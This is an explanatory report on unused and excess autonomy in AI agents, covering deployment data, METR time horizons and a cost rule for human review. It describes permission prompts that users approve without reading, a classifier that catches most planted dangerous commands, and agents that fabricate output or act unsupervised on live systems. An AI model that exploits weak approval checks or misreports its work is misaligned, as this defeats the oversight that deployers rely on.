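# Unused and excess autonomy in AI agents: when capability and permission come apart

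## What does it mean for an agent to be capable of more autonomy than it is given?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or changing records. The person or organisation that puts an agent to work, its deployer, decides how much the agent may do before a human has to step in. Some agents could do more on their own than their deployers allow, while others are allowed to do things that they get wrong too often. Both mismatches can occur in the same agent, because a single agent does many different jobs.

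Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent has to read the test, find the function behind the failure, change two lines and rerun the test, and it has made hundreds of such repairs correctly. But under the default settings, which the programmer has never changed, it stops before every command and waits for approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires users to approve each action manually by default. Over one repair, the programmer might approve nine requests and read only the first three carefully. The agent makes those nine stops because of a setting, and the programmer could switch to auto-approve, which lets it act without confirmation, in less time than it takes to read the first request.

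### Capability, reliability and permission

"Capable" can refer to an agent's capability, which is what it can do at all under decent conditions, or to its reliability, which is how often it gets a task right over many attempts. An agent that fixes a certain kind of bug six times in ten has the capability, but a programmer who must work out which repairs are wrong may be better off without its help.

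Autonomy is the degree to which an agent decides and acts without human direction or approval in a given deployment. The same model can have a lot of autonomy at one company and almost none at another. Anthropic treats autonomy as emerging from the model's behaviour, how the user supervises it and the product's design. This seems right, because an agent with every permission may still stop to ask a question.

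Permitted autonomy is what the agent may do without asking, which the deployer sets through permissions, approval rules and the length of unsupervised work. Much of this is set in the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and permissions and runs it in a loop. Warranted autonomy is the autonomy that the agent's reliability justifies on a task, given how serious an error would be and how much effort supervision takes. Anyone with access to the settings can check permitted autonomy, but assessing warranted autonomy requires evidence about error rates and a judgement about how to weigh errors against supervision, so sensible people can disagree about the same agent.

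### One agent, five roles for its user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that a better model is not automatically a more autonomous one. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and they sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

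Their worked example changes only the user's role, keeping the model, tools and request the same. The model can operate a computer's graphical interface, and the user wants help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022. As an operator, the user plans the work and the agent helps when asked, by suggesting search queries, summarising reports the user has opened and completing lines of code. As a collaborator, the user gets a draft plan, rewrites it, gives the reading to the agent, keeps the data analysis and can take over the agent's part at any time.

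A user acting as a consultant can comment, pause the work or request changes, but can no longer do the agent's part directly. The agent plans and executes the work, and asks the user which literature deserves a closer look. An approver hears from the agent only when something blocks it or a consequential action needs approval. In the example, the agent contacts the approver about a login screen, a missing key for an analysis tool and the format of the final report. An observer has an activity log and an emergency off-switch, and otherwise waits for the report.

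The programmer with the nine clicks, who must confirm every command, is much closer to an operator than to an approver. An approver in this scheme signs off on a handful of important steps. At the operator level, which is the lowest, the agent may also propose actions but carries out none of them until the user agrees.

Feng and colleagues concede that capability influences autonomy, but claim that a developer can set autonomy separately. A developer can make a strong agent consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run alone, which may be sensible if the task is simple and well-scoped. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, yet it has high autonomy if it runs calculations in the background all day with nobody watching. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the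 Agency of LLM-based Agents*, similarly treat agency as independent of measures of intelligence and propose to measure and control it directly.

None of this tells a developer which level to choose, but a test that Feng and colleagues sketch comes closer. The tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no human help. If the agent misses a chosen success threshold, the tester adds approvals, then consultation, and continues down the levels until the agent meets it. The paper offers this as a way to measure an agent's autonomy, though it measures how much help the agent needs. The result is close to warranted autonomy, but the test accounts for downsides only through the choice of threshold. A deployer could compare the result with the level actually in force.

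### A gap with a sign

The gap can be defined as warranted autonomy minus permitted autonomy. If it is positive, the agent has unused autonomy, which Anthropic calls a "deployment overhang", and if it is negative, the agent has excess autonomy. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the subtraction is more a way of thinking than a calculation, but it is often clear which quantity is larger even when the size of the gap is unclear.

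Whether an agent's capability exceeds its permission, or the reverse, depends on the task. The table below gives examples for one hypothetical agent in a small company. The last three tasks resemble work Anthropic found in a sample of its customers' agent activity, but the permissions and verdicts are invented.

| Task | What the deployer permits | What reliability and costs would warrant | Gap |
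|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a failing test in a separate copy of the code | Ask before every command | Finish alone; a human reviews the change at the end | Unused autonomy |
| Send meeting reminders | Send without asking | Send without asking | None |
| Deploy a patch to the live web application | Deploy without asking | Prepare the patch and wait for approval | Excess autonomy |
| Trade cryptocurrency from the company's account | Trade without asking | Suggest trades for a human to place | Excess autonomy |

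The first and third rows require much the same skill, but they differ in how much harm a mistake can do. The programmer can throw away a bad change made in a separate copy, while a bad patch on the live site reaches customers before anyone has looked at it. The company should loosen the first setting and tighten the last two, so an overall statement that it gives its agent "too much" or "too little" autonomy would be useless to it.

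The trading row also shows how hard it can be to judge excess autonomy from outside. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades in its data were real or simulated, and an agent that trades play money on its own has high autonomy but probably no excess autonomy.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Judging whether agents could handle more autonomy than they are given requires a measure of what they can do. A common one is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

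METR uses three collections of tasks, named HCAST, RE-Bench and SWAA. It runs each model around eight times on every task, usually in the same harness, and times humans on the same tasks, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which republishes the results. Human times vary widely. When several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times; an ordinary average would make the estimated task lengths about 25% longer (METR, 2026).

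Next comes a curve. For each model METR fits a logistic function that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, and then finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. One can write the curve as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the model's decline as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h divided by 4^(1/β). With β = 1, a value picked for easy arithmetic, a model with a 50% horizon of five hours has an 80% horizon of 75 minutes. Push the same curve to 98% and the horizon shrinks to about six minutes, although nobody should lean hard on a fitted curve that far into its tail.

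This arithmetic affects how much autonomy an agent warrants. METR cautions that people cannot necessarily delegate every task shorter than an agent's 50% horizon. Some tasks, where reliability is critical and checking is difficult, need success rates of 98% or more before automation is worth it. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The hours in this procedure are the time a human would need for a task, used as a measure of its difficulty, and don't include the model's running time. Anthropic cites METR's estimate that its model Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a human nearly five hours, and notes that this does not describe how long the model runs. The model might finish such a task in twenty minutes. Running time also changes for reasons unrelated to autonomy. Anthropic sells a fast mode for a later model, Opus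 4.6, that generates output 2.5 times faster, so an agent could do the same job with the same permissions in a much shorter session.

The difference between a five-hour horizon and a session of under an hour therefore doesn't measure unused autonomy, because the horizon is in hours of human labour and the session is in minutes of computer time. The test conditions also differ, since METR's tasks involve no human interaction and no real-world consequences. The comparison may still hint that agents have some unused autonomy, and Anthropic interprets it that way, but it can't be used to determine how much.

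### Three senses of "overhang"

An overhang is unused potential that could be exploited quickly once an obstacle is removed. In AI, the term was first applied to hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) gives the standard definition, a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone writes the software. The owners of the first such system could then run many copies almost at once by diverting existing machines to the task. If the software came first, while hardware was still expensive, powerful AI would start out rare. *Computing Overhang*, an entry in the wiki of the LessWrong forum, describes a closely related case in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did.

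Even in this first sense, people did not agree on what they meant. The LessWrong post *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that researchers were using several definitions and that the author's friends gave different answers when asked. It recommends avoiding the term or defining it on each use. One commenter recalled that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "hardware overhang" in his book *Superintelligence* for the narrower question of how fast AI would improve after reaching human level.

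In 2020 Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, extended the word "overhang" to cover AI systems that people could already build but had not thought to. In *Are We in an AI Overhang?* he worried that GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, would trigger projects a hundred times larger within months. Nine months later he called the post "shrill" and wrote that events had fallen well short of his fears. He still believed that far larger budgets were possible, but convincing the people who held them had turned out to be much harder than he had thought. His experience is a reason to doubt arguments that assume potential gets used as soon as it exists.

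Later writers used "overhang" to describe unused ability in the model itself. Ladish (2023), in *The Agency Overhang*, observed that language models did well on problems humans solve quickly and poorly at plans with many steps. He suspected that they had latent planning ability which the right software could draw out, and pointed to AutoGPT, an early harness that let GPT-4 write prompts for itself, store notes in memory and evaluate its last step. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew an explicit analogy with hardware, suggesting that goal-directed agents could query models that plan and forecast well but have no goals of their own.

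Anthropic defines "deployment overhang" as a gap between the autonomy that models are capable of handling and what they exercise in practice. "Exercise in practice" is broader than permission, and it covers situations that have little to do with one another.

Suppose the coding agent from the beginning could move an entire program to a new database, but only with better tools that nobody has built. This capability is unelicited. Elicitation means drawing out what a trained model can do, through prompts, tools, further training or more computation, and until someone does that, no deployer is holding anything back. Now suppose the tools exist and auto-approve is on, but the agent's owner only ever asks it to rename variables. The owner permits all the autonomy the agent could use but leaves its capability unused. In the case of the programmer with the nine clicks, the agent can do the job and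 somebody has asked for it, but the deployer withholds permission.

Only the programmer's case is unused autonomy in the strict sense, and it is the only one that changing the settings would resolve. The database migration requires engineering work, and the owner with the variables would have to come up with a more ambitious idea.

These cases are hard to distinguish in usage data. Anthropic measures how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user, so a short run may reflect a small job as easily as a cautious deployer. Elicitation adds to the difficulty, because a better harness can make an agent more reliable, and so warrant giving it more autonomy, while its permissions stay the same.

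## How much autonomy do deployed agents leave unused?

Nobody seems to have measured unused autonomy directly. The closest attempt is a February 2026 study in which Anthropic analysed millions of interactions between people and agents and concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercised. OpenAI made a related claim about ChatGPT a month earlier. Both companies measured things like how long an agent runs or how much a model reasons before it answers, which depend partly on permission but also on the job, the user and the product. Inferring unused autonomy from these measurements therefore takes some care.

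### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic had two sources of data. In Claude Code, it can follow a session from start to finish and see how long the agent works, when it asks a question and when the user interrupts. But Claude Code is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software. The public API, on which thousands of customers build their own agents, covers many kinds of agent, but there Anthropic sees only single tool calls, such as one file edit or one database query. It sampled 998,481 of these calls and has no reliable way to join them into sessions, so it can't tell how long any of these agents ran.

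The main measure is the length of a turn, one unbroken stretch of work by Claude. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as flat. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January.

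Anthropic also found that people supervise the agent differently as they get used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions run about 20% of them on full auto-approve, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, since someone who approves every command has little need to interrupt.

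Part of this pattern may have more ordinary explanations. Manual approval is the default in this data, so some of the rise in auto-approve comes from people finding the setting. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more correction. Finally, the sample covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching that many sessions.

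The API data has a similar pattern. Some human involvement appears in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Overall, 73% of calls appear to have a human in the loop, 80% come from agents with at least one safeguard, and 0.8% of actions appear irreversible. Claude made all these classifications. Anthropic checked some by hand and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the involvement figures as upper bounds. But customers may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't observe it.

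Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest category of tasks doubled.

### Does smooth growth imply a gap?

Anthropic argues that if turn length depended only on what a model can do, it would jump whenever a better model came out. Turn length rose smoothly across releases, so other factors probably contributed, such as growing trust, more ambitious requests or improvements to the product. On this view, existing models could already have run for longer than they did.

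This rules out the idea that capability is the only limit and that users exploit it at once, but they might still exploit it after a delay. If people need a few weeks with a new model before they give it bigger jobs, the jump at each release becomes a gradual rise, and Anthropic's seven-day rolling average smooths it a bit more.

A change in who uses the product could also produce the slope. Suppose exactly one turn in a thousand lasts longer than 25 minutes. Then some enthusiasts join who account for 1% of all turns, and a tenth of their turns last more than 45 minutes. Their turns alone put one in a thousand above 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile rises at least that far even if existing users change nothing. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't isolate such effects, and it suggests one of them to explain the slip in January. The user base doubled between January and mid-February, and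 people returning from the holidays may have swapped hobby projects for more tightly defined work. Another shift of this kind could have pushed the figure up in the autumn.

Long turns aren't necessarily productive, either. The 99.9th percentile of turn length doesn't show whether the agent finished the job or spent 45 minutes making little progress, so some of the growth could even be excess autonomy.

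Outside data on Claude Code complicates the smoothness claim. The software-analytics vendor Jellyfish collected telemetry from companies that use the tool, and Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports a median turn length of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of about 94 minutes. The longest turns stayed at roughly 70 to 100 minutes with Anthropic's model Opus 4.6, rose above 150 minutes when Opus 4.7 arrived, and then settled near 90. Anthropic found no such jump. Because the longest turns returned to their earlier range, the spike may only show that the first people to switch had the longest jobs. Jellyfish also counts idle time, so a long turn doesn't necessarily mean a long stretch of autonomous work. One agent in its sample ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish.

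Anthropic's breakdown of why work stops may be more useful than the running times. Claude most often stopped itself to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Other reasons included collecting diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), missing credentials or access (12%), and asking for approval (11%). Humans interrupted to supply technical context or corrections 32% of the time, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much 17% of the time. They interrupted to take the next step themselves only 7% of the time.

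The stops for credentials and approval look like limits a deployer set, and the cases where the human took over may be too. The rest mostly involve information the agent lacked or a preference it couldn't know. Claude also did this sorting, and the categories don't cover every stop, so the percentages are rough. Still, they suggest that loosening permissions would remove only a minority of the stops.

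The figures from Anthropic's staff have a different problem. We would expect success to rise and interventions to fall if the agent had simply got better and its users had adjusted. If the agent's capability and the autonomy its users allow it both rise, the gap between them may widen, shrink or stay the same. To show unused autonomy, Anthropic would need evidence that the August sessions would have gone just as well with 3.3 interventions as with 5.4.

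Anthropic also compares its 99.9th percentile turn duration, by then about 42 minutes, with METR's time horizon of five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. It warns that the two are not directly comparable, since METR counts human working time and Anthropic counts elapsed time in sessions where Claude pauses for feedback and people interrupt. In a footnote, Anthropic says it included the comparison because readers who know the METR result would wonder why its own numbers are so much lower, and that it doesn't try to reason across the two metrics. Yet in the main text it concludes that together they suggest practice lags behind what models can handle. That conclusion depends on the reasoning the footnote disclaims, because a 42-minute turn might well contain five hours of human work.

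The auto-approve figures are better evidence than any of the running times. Experienced users choose to give the agent more autonomy and keep using it, so newcomers with similar jobs could probably give it more autonomy too. This assumes that the experienced users are making a considered judgement and haven't just grown tired of approving actions.

### Approvals that nobody reads

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). The figure had risen to 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions now start in a mode that bypasses all permission checks, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

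The 97% approval rate may overstate how much autonomy goes unused, because it would be just as high if people had stopped reading the prompts. An Anthropic experiment suggests that this happens. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

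The testers weren't working on their own code, and people may take more care with a project they could lose. Users do push back when a request seems worth reading, and they reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval. But for individual commands, an agent may already have, in practice, the permission its deployer formally withholds. A programmer who approves every command without reading it gives the agent about as much autonomy as auto-approve would, although the agent still has to wait for each approval.

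Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) help explain why a single approval rate can't describe a policy. Practitioners decided what to permit based on the action's scope and risk, the task and the environment, and they also cared about whether they could undo the action. How closely they watched the agent depended on trust and perceived risk, but also on time and fatigue.

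On 14 August Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, so users no longer approve them individually. In the experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Auto-approve rates after this change can't be compared directly with those in the series that began in February. New users may now run without manual approval only because it is the default, so the later rates won't indicate trust in the way the earlier ones might have.

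Another way to measure autonomy is to ask who makes the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attribute each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, with about eight where the user kept control of execution and about 16 where Claude had taken control of planning.

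Agents also did more per prompt for expert users. One prompt led to about five actions in a typical novice session and twelve in an expert session. Novice sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions at intermediate level or above. Novices left some of the agent's capability unused because they lacked the knowledge to frame a precise request and to notice when the agent had gone wrong, which no permission setting would have fixed.

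The 70% figure may also overstate how much humans decide. In *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October, 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code, and the experimenters randomly chose which option the agent would favour. The analysts went with the favoured option 86% of the time. In a log of such a session, a decision could be attributed to the human even though the agent had largely made it, so agents may exercise more autonomy than these attributions suggest.

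### OpenAI's sevenfold gap

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) uses "overhang" more broadly, defining a capability overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how most people use them. To estimate this gap, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the units of text a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. Across more than 70 countries, the leading ones used three times as many per person as the lagging ones.

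The sevenfold figure partly reflects how often people use ChatGPT. The heavy users consumed almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message as the typical user. Dividing seven by three implies that they also sent a little over twice as many messages, though percentiles don't divide exactly.

None of this measures withheld autonomy. Someone who asks ChatGPT to reword a birthday message uses few reasoning tokens, but hasn't forbidden the model to do anything. Many of the conversations will have involved no action in the world, so there was nothing to permit. The ratio also compares heavy users with typical ones, and almost any product has a gap between the two. If a new model were twice as capable and everybody doubled their use of it, the ratio would still be seven. OpenAI concedes that its measure is an imperfect proxy because it doesn't capture the most the tools can do, but considers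 the estimate conservative because the comparison leaves out the most advanced users. Its own employees average fifteen times the typical Plus user's consumption.

The ratio does measure depth of use, but shallow use can have several causes. OpenAI favors the explanation that people and countries lack the "agency" to turn access into results. People may also use a tool lightly because it is awkward or isn't good enough at their work. OpenAI reports that 19% of active paying users of ChatGPT Enterprise have never used data analysis, and 14% have never used reasoning. Some of them might gain a lot from trying these features, while others may have avoided them after seeing a colleague have to correct the output.

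There is evidence that some workers had good reason to give AI only small jobs. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared human and agent workflows on 16 realistic tasks in fields such as data analysis, writing and design. The agents were 88% to 97% faster than an average human worker, but their work was worse, and some of it contained fabrications. Workers became about 24% more efficient when they used AI to augment their existing way of working, but slowed down by about 18% when they used it to automate the work, largely because they spent time checking and debugging. The models have improved a great deal since, so the numbers are probably out of date, but low use alone still doesn't show whether users are timid or well informed.

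Both companies also have a commercial interest in the idea of an overhang, because it implies that customers should use more of what they sell. OpenAI's proposed remedy is its own OpenAI for Countries programme, which offers partnerships to governments. The programme's head, the former British chancellor George Osborne, presented the research and announced new offerings in the same post, *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026). *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's article on Anthropic's study, noted that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, were pushing a similar narrative. Anthropic did publish the January slip and a long list of limitations, and the commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to separate the counts from the companies' interpretation of them.

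### Limits that builders chose

Surveys of people who build agents give more direct evidence about permission, because builders can explain why they set the limits they did. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners between July and October 2025 and kept the responses about 86 systems in production or pilot use. They also interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed agents. Of the 60 systems with data on this question, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five.

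The interviewed teams limited their agents' steps on purpose, citing the complexity of the problem, the unpredictability of the agent's planning and the need for quick responses. Sixteen of the 20 used workflows with a predefined structure. For instance, an agent that handles insurance approvals always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and has freedom only within each stage. Another diagnoses faults in running systems and recommends a fix, which an engineer then carries out. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, in an isolated environment where automated checks tested the results.

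Pan and colleagues describe the ten-step limit as deliberately trading capability for controllability. Whether it leaves autonomy unused depends on how well the agents would have done with more steps. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) takes the survey as a sign that they would have done badly, because models were not yet reliable enough for long autonomous work. If so, the limit was about right and left no autonomy unused.

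The interviews don't clearly establish how much autonomy goes unused, though. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a set of test tasks with known correct answers) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. Without an error rate for longer runs, a team can't easily tell whether its limit is too strict or too loose. Some low step counts may not reflect a limit at all, because an eight-step workflow needs a human's attention after eight steps even if the team trusts the agent.

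The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in their sample. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and the survey respondents leaned towards the researchers' professional networks. They also warn against taking the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The timing may matter most, because teams that named their models were using ones such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which much stronger models have since replaced. A team that has upgraded its model but kept its old limit may well have unused autonomy now, even if it had none in 2025.

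### The same models in different workplaces

OpenAI's data on Codex, its agent for coding and other office work, offers a cleaner test of whether capability is the only limit. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues compared people with personal accounts, people with accounts through an organisation, and OpenAI's own workers in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026). They reason that if adoption depended only on what the model can do, use should look similar wherever the same model is available.

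In the 28 days before mid-June 2026, fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex, against 17.3% of organisational users and nearly everyone at OpenAI. The 17.3% is a share of active users at organisations that already have OpenAI accounts, not the share of firms that have deployed agents. About two-thirds of the organisational Codex users never ran two agents at once during the week the researchers examined, while 28.6% of OpenAI's staff ran five or more at some point. On one day in June, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the daily total was about 71 hours, which requires several agents running in parallel.

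This comparison is between groups at a single time, so it avoids some of the problems with Anthropic's trend. Something other than the model must account for much of the difference, but permission is only one candidate. OpenAI's workers face no usage limits, know the models well, share tips constantly and often do work that is close to the systems they are building. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI, point to access to files, management expectations, skills and arrangements for reviewing output. A deployer could change some of these in the settings, but others would take months of reorganisation.

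The same research found that by May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take an experienced human more than eight hours, up from 2.1%. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) notes that a model estimated those durations from a 0.1% sample of users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their queries. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) calls the thresholds directional. The figures also measure requests, which may differ a good deal from what the agent delivered.

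Product design can matter more than any of this. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) compared two products from the AI company Perplexity, an answer engine called Search and an agent called Computer, by matching sessions that began with nearly identical queries. Computer worked autonomously for 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds. A user who typed the question into Search wasn't being cautious, and may not have known that the agent existed.

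### The missing experiment

All these studies observe the autonomy that agents exercised or the limits on it. In every case, it is an inference that the agents would have done well with more. Testing this would require giving the same agent the same tasks under tight and loose permissions, then comparing the results, including any damage and the human time spent on supervision. Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with auto mode does part of this by testing how well each catches dangerous commands, but it doesn't show how much more work the agent could have done correctly without supervision.

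Few people outside the AI companies can run such a test on real work. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a handful of labs hold most of the data on real use, and that their published analyses often answer the labs' own questions. It has begun letting outsiders design studies. Three research groups did so in a pilot, although Anthropic still collected the data for them.

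Some unused autonomy probably exists in coding, where experienced users choose looser settings and people can test the output before it does harm. Its size is unknown, and fatigue has already weakened some of the restrictions that would count towards it. There is too little evidence to tell whether other fields have unused autonomy. Software accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API data and no other field accounts for more than a few per cent, so low autonomy in law or medicine may only mean that hardly anyone has tried using agents there.

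## How reliable must an agent be before more autonomy is justified?

A restriction leaves autonomy unused only if the agent would do well enough without the restriction, so a deployer has to decide what "well enough" means. The deployer can start by comparing the cost of reviewing the agent's work with what the review saves.

### A break-even rule

Suppose an agent does the same kind of job many times, and a human reviews each result before it takes effect. Let p be the share of jobs the agent gets right, L the loss from an error that gets through, s the cost of one review, and c the share of errors the reviewer catches. Assume a caught error causes no further loss.

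With review, the deployer pays s on every job and still loses L whenever the reviewer misses an error, which averages s + (1 − p)(1 − c)L per job. Without review, the average loss is (1 − p)L. Review therefore saves (1 − p)cL and costs s, so dropping it pays when

(1 − p)cL < s

which is the same as

p > 1 − s/(cL)

Suppose a review costs $20 and catches every error. If an error costs $200, dropping the review saves money only if the agent succeeds more than 90% of the time. If an error costs $20,000, the threshold rises to 99.9%. The 98% that METR mentions for critical work is the right threshold when an error that a review would catch costs fifty times as much as the review.

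Now suppose the reviewer catches only half the errors. With L at $200, the threshold for working without review falls to 80%, because poor review is less likely to be worth its cost. The lower threshold doesn't make the agent any safer. At exactly 80% reliability, the deployer loses $40 per job on average to errors without review. With review, the total is the same, $20 in errors and $20 for the reviewing. If the agent's work is worth only $30 a job, the deployer should stop using it for that job or find a better way to check it.

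The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. If c is therefore 0.136 and L is $200, a $20 review isn't worth its cost for any agent that succeeds more than about 26% of the time. A cheaper, more accurate check remains worthwhile at much higher success rates. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and if each check cost ten cents (an invented price), it would be worth keeping until the agent succeeded about 99.94% of the time.

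### Where the rule fails

The rule averages losses over many jobs, which is reasonable for a company that can absorb a bad result. But a company that goes bankrupt after one error has no later jobs to average over, and it makes little sense to average a death against a thousand saved reviews. If L is set at $20 million to cover such cases, the threshold is 99.9999%, or one error in a million jobs, which hardly any deployer could establish by testing. For irreversible or catastrophic actions, it is better to keep the approval or remove the agent's ability to take them, however high p appears to be.

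Even when the average loss is the right measure, it can be hard to estimate. Suppose 99 errors in 100 cost $20 and the other one costs $1 million. The average loss is about $10,000, but a deployer who has seen 50 errors has a 60% chance of having seen only $20 errors. In that case, the deployer would probably estimate L at $20 and stop reviewing.

Agents that operate ordinary software are particularly likely to have losses like this. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that a mistake that would only affect the text in a chat can delete a file, leak a secret or transfer money when an agent is acting in live software. The outcome may depend on a single checkbox or command argument. They conclude that task success alone is not enough to measure reliability, because the damage also depends on the agent's permissions and on who is watching.

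The rule also omits losses to anyone other than the deployer. If an agent sends a customer's records to the wrong address, much of the loss falls on the customer, and a deployer who counts only its own losses will stop reviewing too early. Errors may also occur together, since a thousand copies of one model can all misread the same new form at once. And a deployer who stops reviewing can no longer measure p, which is a reason to keep checking a sample even when full review is no longer worthwhile.

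### What time horizons imply at 95% and 99%

METR's time horizons give a rough idea of which jobs might meet a given threshold. In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes the following month. Two points are enough to fix METR's curve. With h at 960 minutes and the 80% point at 186, the steepness is

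β = ln 4 / ln(960/186) ≈ 0.84

and the task length at any other success rate P is h divided by (P/(1 − P))^(1/β). That gives about 29 minutes at 95% and 4 minutes at 99%.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the same model's 80% horizon as 4 hours. Using that figure roughly doubles the task lengths at high success rates. The table shows both versions. For each success rate, it also shows the largest loss per error at which an agent could go without a $20 review that catches every error.

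| Success rate | Largest loss per error | Task length if the 80% horizon is 3 h 06 min | Task length if the 80% horizon is 4 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $40 | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | $100 | 3 h 06 min | 4 h |
| 90% | $200 | 71 min | 107 min |
| 95% | $400 | 29 min | 51 min |
| 99% | $2,000 | 4 min | 10 min |
| 99.9% | $20,000 | 16 seconds | 58 seconds |

These lengths are illustrative and shouldn't be used to set permissions. Both inputs describe a model near the limit of METR's test suite, and everything below the 80% row is extrapolated. The extrapolation is sensitive to the 50% horizon, for which 16 hours is a lower bound. If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed at 3 hours 6 minutes, the curve would be flatter and the 95% length would drop from 29 minutes to about 13, so improvement on long tasks would make the model appear worse at short ones.

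Evidence also suggests that the curve has the wrong shape in this region. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. If so, agents probably fail at short tasks for reasons other than length, so cutting a job from 29 minutes to 4 would do little to make the agent more reliable, and the extra four percentage points in the table may not exist.

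METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 29-minute horizon could then be anywhere from 13 to 68 minutes. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

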